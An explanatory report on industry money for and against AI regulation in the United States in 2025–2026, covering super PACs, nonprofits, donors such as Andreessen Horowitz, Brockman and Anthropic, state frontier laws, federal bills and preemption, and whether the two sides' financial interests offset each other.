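# Industry money against AI regulation, and whether the financial interests on both sides cancel out

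## What are the two sides fighting over, and what would it mean for their interests to cancel?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on artificial intelligence, but several states have passed their own. Since 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have spent heavily on elections and lobbying to influence whether those state laws survive and what Congress replaces them with. The two largest political groups involved had together raised more than $200 million by the end of June 2026, according to totals they supplied for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

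Groups and donors on one side oppose strict AI rules, or want a single, less demanding federal standard in place of state laws. Their main election group is Leading the Future, whose largest backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The other side wants binding safety, transparency or liability rules for AI developers, and opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal law replaces them. Its main group is Public First Action, to which the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million. People with a commercial interest in AI fund both sides, which could lead someone to say that the interests cancel out. That claim could mean several things.

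### State laws and the push to override them

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for developers of the most capable ("frontier") AI models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the laws' requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois, whose governor signed its law in July 2026, also requires yearly audits (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*, 2026). All three laws let a developer meet some state duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

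State AI law covers much more than frontier safety, though. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists bills from a single legislative session that apply to employers, advertisers, healthcare providers and chatbot companies. One would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing a worker. A company that sells hiring software and a company that trains frontier models may both complain about "state AI laws" but mean quite different laws.

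Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Republicans in Congress have tried and failed several times to pass a preemption law. The Trump administration has meanwhile tried to achieve part of this without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order in December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.

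None of these steps is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law. The steps may still have had some effect. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices. It is unclear how much the lawsuits influenced that decision.

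### Proposals for federal safety rules

In June 2026, trading federal rules for a pause on state ones still had support in both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would have done roughly that. By November, Trahan had rewritten the bill, now called the FRONTIER Act, around "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective.

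The FRONTIER Act is now one of three main proposals, none of them law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), who plainly want such bills to pass, compare it in *The strongest AI bills yet* with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but they differ a good deal in strictness. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

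None of the three would override stronger state laws. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, says it leaves Utah room to set its own safeguards. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, which should help such bills there. The Senate is harder because most legislation needs 60 votes.

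How strict AI rules should be and whether federal law should override state law are separate questions, though people often conflate them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have placed a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A company could back that draft because it wants strict rules or because it wants to be free of state laws.

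### Where the sides agree and where they part

Both camps say they want some guardrails, and both want to protect children online. They are closer than their advertising suggests, even on preemption. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework". He denied that it opposes state laws as such, and pointed to its support for the final version of New York's RAISE Act. Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, said that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

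The two sides are fighting mainly over what a federal law must contain before it may displace state laws. The groups describe their positions on this vaguely. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, Leading the Future's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI. Anthropic said it was giving to a group that resists federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". The dispute depends almost entirely on which rules count as stifling and which safeguards count as adequate, and a few words of statutory text on those questions could be worth a great deal of money.

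### The legal channels for the money

Some of the money goes into elections and some into lobbying. Disclosure rules differ between channels, so the public may learn a donor's name within weeks or never.

The basic unit of outside election spending is the independent expenditure. The Federal Election Commission's guidance, *Understanding independent expenditures*, defines it as spending on a communication that expressly urges the election or defeat of an identified candidate and is not coordinated with any candidate, campaign or party. The law sets no limit on the amount. Spending coordinated with a campaign counts as a contribution to that campaign and is subject to contribution limits, or is illegal if a corporation or union paid for it.

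A super PAC is a political committee that makes only independent expenditures. Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces super PACs to two court decisions in 2010. *Citizens United* let corporations and unions spend their own funds on independent expenditures, and *SpeechNow* held that the government could not limit contributions to committees that make only those expenditures. Under FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*, a super PAC may accept unlimited sums from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees, but nothing from foreign nationals or federal contractors. It may not give money to candidates, and it must report its donors to the FEC. Under FEC's *Independent expenditures*, it must also report its spending within 48 hours once the total on a race reaches $10,000, and within 24 hours for sums of $1,000 or more in the last weeks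 before an election.

A 501(c)(4), named for its section of the tax code, is a nonprofit "social welfare" organisation. The federal tax agency, the IRS, allows it to lobby as its primary activity and to do some election work, as long as election work is not its primary activity. Chung (2025), in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, explains that this limit depends on the facts of each case rather than a fixed percentage, and that Congress has barred the IRS from spending money on a clearer rule. These groups have to disclose very little about their donors. Since 2020 they have had to report the size of large gifts to the IRS but not who gave them, though they must keep the names on file in case the IRS asks. If the group itself makes more than $250 of independent expenditures in an election, it must report that spending under the rules in FEC's *Other filers*,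 and it may then have to name some contributors.

A donor can give to a 501(c)(4), which then gives to a super PAC, which truthfully reports the nonprofit as its donor. This is the usual route for dark money, meaning political spending whose original donors the public cannot see. The Congressional Research Service notes that super PAC filings do not necessarily disclose the original source of the money.

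Lobbying is disclosed under a separate system. According to GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest yearly audit by Congress's watchdog agency, a lobbying firm must register for each client that pays it more than $3,500 in a quarter, and an organisation with its own lobbyists must register if it expects to spend more than $16,000. Quarterly reports then name the client, the lobbyists, the general issues, the chambers and agencies they lobbied, and the income or expenses. A person who spends less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist for that client, so a good deal of strategic advice goes unreported. The reported sums seem fairly reliable, since lobbyists could document the income or expenses in an estimated 94 percent of reports. Lobbyists were worse at disclosing previous government jobs, which about 22 percent of reports may have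 failed to do properly. The audit does not cover people who should have registered but never did.

### Three things "cancel" can mean

Someone who says the interests cancel may mean that the sides are evenly matched, either in their budgets or in their stakes. A party's stake is how much its wealth or income would change if a given rule passed. A stake can be many times what the party spends, so sides with equal budgets may have unequal stakes.

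Or they may mean that the effects of the two sides' spending offset each other, so the law ends up about where it would have been if neither had spent anything.

Or they may be making a claim about evidence. On this view, both sides are biased, so an observer can ignore who is paying and weigh what each side says.

These are easy to confuse, and an invented case shows why they should be kept separate. A town council is voting on whether landlords must fit sprinklers in old buildings. The landlords campaign against the rule, and a sprinkler company campaigns for it. Without any campaigning, the council would pass the rule by five votes to four. Sprinklers cost $5,000 a flat. A resident who does not know this hears one estimate from each side and takes the midpoint, without asking who produced either. The campaigns could play out in three ways.

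| | Landlords: stake, budget | Company: stake, budget | Vote | Cost estimates: landlords, company | Resident's midpoint | The only claim that is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | $1 million, $50,000 | $1 million, $50,000 | Fails 4–5 | $9,000, $4,000 | $6,500 | The sides are evenly matched |
| Version B | $10 million, $500,000 | $1 million, $50,000 | Passes 5–4 | $9,000, $7,000 | $8,000 | The effects offset |
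| Version C | $10 million, $500,000 | $1 million, $50,000 | Fails 4–5 | $7,000, $3,000 | $5,000 | The resident can ignore funding |

In version A the landlords campaign better and win over one councillor, while the company wins over none. In version B the company has a tenth of the money, yet each side wins over one councillor, so the result is the same as if neither had campaigned. The resident still gets the cost of sprinklers wrong because both estimates are too high. The landlords want the rule to look expensive, and the company is quoting for its top model. Opponents on a rule can still have reason to mislead in the same direction about a fact. In version C the errors happen to be equal and opposite, but the resident could not have known that without already knowing what sprinklers cost.

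The claims also need different evidence. Filings and company valuations are evidence of whether the sides are evenly matched. Showing that their effects offset would require comparing actual policy with the policy Congress would have made if nobody had spent anything, which nobody can observe directly. Whether an observer can safely ignore funding depends on the question, because two sources may err in opposite directions about the cost of a rule but in the same direction about the need for it.

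Talk of cancelling also assumes that the two sides' interests are opposed. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) rejects that assumption almost outright. The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on political money, puts OpenAI and Anthropic together in "Big AI", a small group of companies, executives and investors who profit from AI and want a say in how government regulates it. Even on a less sweeping view, the two sides' interests partly overlap, because leaders on both sides have said they could accept a federal law that displaces state laws, if it were the right one. A voter who wants the states to keep the last word whatever Congress passes gets no help from the rivalry on that point, however evenly the two sides spend.

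## Who pays to keep AI rules light?

Almost all the money publicly reported by Leading the Future, the largest group favoring lighter AI rules, came from four people. Meta pays for its own committees, which work on state elections. A third group, Innovation Council Action, promised to spend $100 million supporting President Trump's AI agenda, but there is little sign that it ever had the money. These funders all dislike strict AI laws, but they are in different businesses, so a rule that suits one can hurt another.

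### Leading the Future

A group of investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future in August 2025. Their launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), named as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The group promised to oppose restrictive policies and the politicians who backed them. Fortune (2025) reported that it would align with the regulatory views of David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI and crypto adviser.

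Two political consultants run the group, one from each party. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, whose clients include more than half of the Republican leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto used to work for two New York Democrats, Senator Chuck Schumer and Governor Andrew Cuomo.

The main super PAC collects the money and passes most of it on. It had made no independent expenditures of its own by early June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Voters see ads from Think Big, which spends on races involving Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican whom the network also supports, called him a "MAGA warrior". Campaign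 Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint alleging that both arms hid their spending behind shell companies. A newer super PAC, Building the Future, began advertising in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres.

The network also has a nonprofit, Build American AI, which, as a 501(c)(4), does not have to name its donors. It began with a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, explains that such a nonprofit can run ads that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. If the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to file a yearly IRS return showing the total it raised.

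### Money given and money promised

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a project that tracks political money, lists the donors named in the network's filings. The list below combines those names with NOTUS's account of who gave to which committee.

| Donor | Business | Given in 2025 | Given in 2026 | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Andreessen Horowitz (venture capital) | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
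| Ben Horowitz | Andreessen Horowitz | $12.5 million | $12.5 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI (model developer) | $12.5 million | none | Leading the Future |
| Anna Brockman | Married to Greg Brockman | $12.5 million | none | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway | SV Angel (venture capital) | $500,000 | none | Think Big |
| Joe Lonsdale's company | 8VC (venture capital) | $250,000 | none | American Mission |
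| Perplexity | AI search | $100,000 | none | Leading the Future |

These gifts total just under $76 million, of which the four largest donors gave $75 million. Citation Needed reports $80.8 million, but that figure seems to count $5 million twice, because Think Big's reported income includes a $5 million transfer from Leading the Future.

The network's own figures are much higher. In January 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Leading the Future's filing for the period showed $50.3 million, and direct gifts to the two arms from Conway and Lonsdale's company bring the total to about $51 million. The network also said it had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026, whereas Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the combined figure in the filings at $49.6 million.

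Part of the $74 million gap may be money held by Build American AI and other groups that do not report to the Federal Election Commission. The rest is probably money that had been promised but not yet given. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and Andreessen and Horowitz gave a further $25 million between them in February. If the January announcement already counted that $25 million and the Brockmans' 2026 payment, the two would explain $50 million of the gap and leave about $24 million for the groups that do not file. No filing confirms this, but Leading the Future took in $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, and the network's announced total rose only to "more than $140 million", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. This suggests that the January figure already included some of the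 new money.

The Brockmans never gave their second $25 million. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, relays a *New York Times* report that Leading the Future had expected it in the first quarter. In June Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had no plans to give more and that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become for them. He did not announce the change publicly, and the news did not come out until the end of September. Anyone who quoted the $125 million before then may have counted $25 million that the network never received.

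Despite the loss, the group had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after transferring $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

It is less clear whether the Brockmans' gift should count as OpenAI money. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) says that the company has given nothing to any super PAC, that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity, and that OpenAI neither directs Leading the Future nor has "visibility into their operations". Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* disputes that account and reports that staff had pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, about the relationship at a tense meeting shortly before the statement. Brockman has said that he disagreed with some of the group's spending.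 This evidence doesn't justify listing OpenAI as a donor. But Brockman co-founded the company and still helps to run it, so he has a financial interest in AI rules whether or not he gave as its president.

### The cryptocurrency model

Leading the Future copies Fairshake, a super PAC that cryptocurrency companies and their investors funded for the 2024 elections. The two share a strategist, Vlasto, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of Fairshake's largest donors. Moore (2025) made the comparison in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* within days of Leading the Future's launch.

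*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a model in which the industry builds up a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the rules it wants, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Most politicians are never attacked, but knowing that they could be is enough to influence them. Few voters choose a member of Congress for their views on crypto, so a member who takes on the industry gains little and risks millions of dollars of hostile advertising, which need not mention crypto. Supporting likely winners is much cheaper and earns some goodwill from people who will soon be voting on bills.

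Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* reports that Fairshake won almost all the races it spent on, and argues that it probably also persuaded many other politicians to go easy on the industry. The win rate is weak evidence of the money's influence, because a group that mostly backs favourites will mostly win even if its ads have no effect. The effect on other politicians could be much larger, but it is hard to measure because it consists partly of bills that nobody introduces.

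Leading the Future's spending follows the pattern closely. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million of independent expenditures on 50 candidates. The network spent $8.2 million of that against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. That was essentially all of its attack money, and none of it went against a Republican. Another $5.2 million supported Darline Graham, a Republican who ran for the Senate in South Carolina and lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The other 48 candidates got about $500,000 each on average. In late October, Sledge found that most of the network's general-election money was going to safe seats.

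Brad Carson, who co-founded the rival Public First network, doubts that the method will work for AI. He told NOTUS that everyone has a view on AI, so the industry cannot count on "a complacent public". Carson has an interest in saying this, but his point is reasonable. The threat works best when voters do not care about the issue, and if they do care, an attack paid for by AI investors could help its target.

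### Meta and the state elections

Meta is not among Leading the Future's disclosed donors. The company set up a committee for California elections in August 2025 and, a month later, the American Technology Excellence Project, a national committee for state races. A Meta spokesperson said the company was putting "tens of millions" into the national committee, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*. A Republican operative and a Democratic consulting firm run the national committee, which supports candidates from both parties.

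Meta concentrates on the states because most of the laws it worries about come from there. The company counted 1,100 state technology proposals in 2025. Congress passes few technology laws, while bills often get through state legislatures fairly easily. Meta now names four political organisations through which it supports state candidates, including Forge the Future Project and Making Our Tomorrow. Because these organisations work on state races, most of Meta's election spending does not appear in federal filings.

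Google and Meta also provided most of the money for California Leads, a committee that spent $17 million on races for the state legislature in 2026, according to Wolffe (2026), in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races*. Another committee, Grow California, spent $24 million and was funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Both committees mostly backed moderate Democrats over more left-wing ones.

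Not all of the technology money in California was spent against AI safety rules. In one Assembly district in Orange and Los Angeles counties, outside groups spent $9.2 million in under two months to help Mark Pulido against a fellow Democrat, Ada Briceño. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, who are affected by quite different state laws. Johnson and Kimelman (2026), in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*, also point to a series of California bills on data centres that technology companies had been trying to shape.

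Johnson and Kimelman report that the industry answers critics by saying technology companies advocate for themselves like any other interest group. Meta says it expects nothing in return for its campaign contributions, and that it chooses candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests". Both statements can be true, because a company that helps elect people who already agree with it does not need to bargain with them.

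### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 with plans to spend more than $100 million on the midterms. *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* (Macias, 2026) reports that the group would support candidates who favoured deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter AI rules. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads the group, and Sacks endorsed it. It planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to help.

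The group may exist because opponents of strict rules disagreed with one another. Leading the Future gives to Democrats as well as Republicans, and Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that AI money was not going only to promote the president's agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*.

By June, Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* was describing a "stuttering start". In November, *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the $100 million had never materialised. The group had set up a political committee and dissolved it without raising or spending anything, and Hashim found no record of gifts to other committees. It has since sponsored a policy event and registered a lobbyist.

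Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), and its donors are not public. Hashim found a company filing in Utah that lists three directors, two of whom are the president and the chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded. A Craft spokesperson said that the firm was neither a donor nor involved, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing ties the group more closely to people around Sacks, but it is not evidence that Sacks or Craft funded it. Because the donors are unknown, the $100 million should not be counted in anyone's total for now.

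### The case for lighter rules

Groups that want light AI rules most often argue that obeying many different laws is costly. In *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI*, Alliance for the Future asks for one national policy, "not fifty distinct and contradictory ones". Meta similarly objects to a "growing patchwork" of state rules. If two states define a risky system differently, or require separate reports on the same incident, a company has to do the work twice, and users may be no safer.

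The strength of this argument depends on how much the laws differ. Meta's 1,100 were proposals, and most proposals never become law. The three state frontier laws already overlap a good deal and make some room for federal standards. The argument is stronger for state laws on hiring, healthcare and chatbots, which vary more. Even there, it supports having one set of rules, and a strict federal law would solve the problem just as well as a lenient one. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework that "protects the safety of users, families, and communities", while NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. Which description is fairer depends on what the group would accept in the federal law.

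Another argument against strict rules is that they burden start-ups more than large companies. Andreessen and Horowitz have made this argument for years under the name "Little Tech", though Leading the Future's launch statement does not include it. Many compliance costs are about the same for a large company as for a small one. If a yearly audit cost $500,000, it would take 10 percent of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in revenue, but 0.005 percent for a company with $10 billion. Strict rules could therefore protect the largest companies from competition, even if lawmakers meant to restrain those companies.

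Sacks goes further and argues that the large companies want this to happen (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He has warned of "regulatory capture", in which rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The worry about small companies is serious, but lawmakers can deal with much of it by exempting them, and most start-ups already fall outside the state frontier laws. The worry is more serious for laws that cover any business using AI to make decisions about people, as Colorado's original act did.

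The argument about China gets the most attention in Washington. Moffatt and Vlasto say that leadership in AI will decide economic growth and national security, and that lawmakers "can't afford to be distracted by demagoguery". On this view, if American rules slow American developers, Chinese developers will catch up or pull ahead, and the world will end up using AI built under a government that Americans trust less.

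The strength of the China argument depends heavily on how much a particular rule would slow developers down. A large developer can publish a safety framework or report an incident without delaying a model by much. Waiting for approval before each release, as under the MONITOR Act, could delay it by weeks or months. Leaders of the side that wants light rules still tend to use the argument against all proposals.

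The fight over the RAISE Act is an example. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes Moffatt and Vlasto saying that Bores's legislation "would handcuff" the whole country's ability to lead on AI. Governor Kathy Hochul was then considering a weaker version, and Vlasto points out that Leading the Future supported the final law. The group was evidently willing to accept a state AI law if the terms suited it, though it kept spending against Bores.

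### Different businesses want different rules

Venture investors own parts of many young companies, most of which use AI rather than build frontier models, so laws on hiring software or medical chatbots can matter more to them than frontier safety rules. Some also invest in rival developers. Conway owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Transformer, so he has less reason than Brockman to care which of the two does better and more reason to care how fast the whole industry grows.

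A large model developer can afford testing and audits that would strain a smaller rival. OpenAI says it supports "rigorous testing of powerful AI systems" and "strong safety standards". That may be sincere, but the position also costs a company of its size fairly little. The developers' disagreement with Sacks became open in the autumn of 2026. Hashim reports that AI companies called for the government to coordinate a slowdown and that Sacks strongly opposed them. Innovation Council Action, a group that favors lighter rules, repeated Sacks's arguments and so was campaigning against something AI companies were asking for.

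Chip makers earn more when people buy more computing. The Campaign Legal Center counts Nvidia, the largest chip maker, among the companies with an interest in AI policy. Limits on data centres or chip exports would affect Nvidia much more than a duty to report incidents. Its interest in exports also conflicts with the favourite argument of those who want light rules, that China might overtake the United States. Someone whose main worry is China has good reason to stop advanced chips from going there, but Nvidia has publicly opposed tighter limits on those sales.

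Social media companies have concerns that a model developer may not share. Meta wants Congress to preserve Section 230, the law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. It also wants app stores to check users' ages and get a parent's approval before a child downloads an app. That would put much of the work on Apple and Google, which run the two main app stores. Meta is lobbying for this requirement while it and Google fund the same committee in California.

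## Who pays for stricter AI rules, and what could they gain?

Anthropic is the largest known donor to the campaign for stricter AI rules. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, the main group on that side, on the condition that none of it be used to elect anyone. The group's election ads have depended on money from Anthropic's employees, other AI researchers and donors whose names are not public. Critics say that Anthropic is using fear of AI to get rules that would hurt its competitors. The company's record on particular bills gives that charge only limited support, but a draft law it circulated in Congress in 2026 would have shielded AI developers, including Anthropic, from stricter regulation.

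### Public First Action and its super PACs

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded Public First Action to counter Leading the Future. It is a 501(c)(4), so it can keep its donors' names private. It works with three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. Public First PAC passes money on, mainly to Jobs and Democracy, and buys no ads of its own.

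Citation Needed's *Public First* counts $23.3 million in independent expenditures by the network across 14 races. More than half, $13.2 million, supported Alex Bores, Leading the Future's main target. About $1 million supported Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor. The network spent less than $1 million attacking candidates, all of them Republicans.

Most of the money for these ads came through the nonprofit Public First Action. In April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that the group had given the super PACs at least $5.5 million. It sent nearly $10 million more to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, according to Axios. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* reports that the group also gave $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a separate committee that ran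 ads for the candidate Manny Rutinel. Public First Action says it did not choose those ads.

Public First PAC has to name its donors. Transformer lists $4.91 million in gifts to it by the end of September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and five Anthropic employees gave about $2.15 million between them. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000, and Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind gave $250,000. Almost all the rest was a $1 million transfer from Public First Action.

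Amodei donated in a personal capacity, as Greg Brockman of OpenAI did on the other side, but both have a financial interest in AI rules.

### What can Anthropic's gifts pay for?

News outlets have disagreed about whether Anthropic's own money can go into elections. When Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million in February, it said the gift would support "public education about AI" and promote safeguards, and mentioned no restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as campaign money, as did many other outlets.

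In April an Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that the company had barred the group from using the gift to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*). When Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift in July, it wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for "federal, state, or local office".

The public filings are consistent with that statement. Citation Needed still describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic and lists $3.15 million under the company's name, but that is exactly what Amodei and the five employees gave personally. In September the Campaign Legal Center counted Anthropic among developers giving money "in an open effort to elect candidates", which also conflicts with the condition.

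The condition may have more to do with the law than with restraint. Transformer says that Anthropic revealed the restriction only after the outlet asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by federal contractors. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the reports. Transformer argues that the mistaken reports probably helped the group, because politicians and other donors believed that a very rich company was ready to pay for campaigns.

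A gift can increase what a group spends on elections even if the group spends none of the gift on them. Suppose a nonprofit has $30 million in unrestricted funds and plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the nonprofit can pay for the same education programme with the gift and spend all $30 million of its own money on elections.

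Tax law would stop the nonprofit from going quite that far, because people usually read it as limiting a 501(c)(4)'s election work to half of its spending. But the company's gift also raises this limit, from $15 million on a $30 million budget to $25 million on a $50 million budget.

It is hard to tell how much this mattered for Public First Action. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, the group had raised more than $80 million before Anthropic's second gift, so about $60 million had come from other donors. By the end of June it had sent roughly $15 million to its super PACs. Unless the other donors attached conditions too, the group already had more election money than it was using, and Anthropic's gift may have made little difference to its campaign spending.

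Education is also hard to distinguish from campaigning. Public First Action ran ads saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. These ads could help Gottheimer win even though they do not tell anyone how to vote.

### Smaller donors and philanthropists

Two Democratic organisers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller super PAC, in June 2026 with money from technology workers, unions and parents. The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) reported that it had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million. Less than two weeks later it had under $400,000 in cash, so the $5 million probably included a lot of pledged money, as did some of Leading the Future's early totals. The alliance campaigns for workers' rights as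 well as AI safety, and unions have an economic interest in rules that protect their members' jobs.

Philanthropists have paid for a lot of the research and policy work that campaigners for strict rules rely on. The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on the risks of advanced AI, including technical research, university centres, think tanks and fellowships that place people in government. Another prominent funder is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic.

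There is no public evidence that Coefficient Giving pays for the election campaigns. In 2025 the *New York Times* linked Moskovitz, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar to plans for Public First. A representative told Gizmodo that neither Moskovitz nor his philanthropic organisations were funding the effort.

### Profit, salaries and belief

People might pay for stricter rules because they expect to make money from them, because their organisation needs a cause to keep its funding, or because they think AI is dangerous. Many probably have more than one of these motives, but each would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

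A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Anthropic denies that the policies it supports are for its own benefit, and says that good governance means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". But Anthropic could still profit from more scrutiny if, for example, a rule cost it $10 million a year and slowed a competitor enough to bring Anthropic $50 million a year in extra profit.

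Profit is a less convincing explanation for the employees' gifts. An employee who owned 0.01% of Anthropic would recoup a $500,000 gift only if it raised the company's value by $5 billion, which one gift to a super PAC is very unlikely to do. Profit explains Woolverton's gift even less well, because she works for one of Anthropic's main competitors. This argument is much weaker for Amodei and Brockman, since founders own far larger shares.

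Staff at advocacy groups that favor strict rules depend on donors who already think the danger is serious, and a group that announced the danger had passed would struggle to raise money. This gives them a reason to dwell on alarming evidence and to find new dangers when lawmakers deal with old ones, but little reason to care whether Anthropic or OpenAI sells more software. Staff at groups that oppose strict rules depend on their donors in the same way, and would find it just as awkward to announce that a strict law had done no harm.

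There is good evidence that many of these people sincerely believe AI is dangerous. In 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on preventing accidents in AI systems. But sincere people can still be biased. If Amodei believes that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the most careful developer, he will tend to think that whatever helps Anthropic also makes the world safer, and he could support a self-serving rule with a clear conscience.

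### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks made the best-known version of the charge in October 2025, when he was still at the White House. In reply to Jack Clark's essay about his fear of advanced AI, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. A few days later he accused the company of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states". According to 404 Media, he was referring to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI rules and its support for SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

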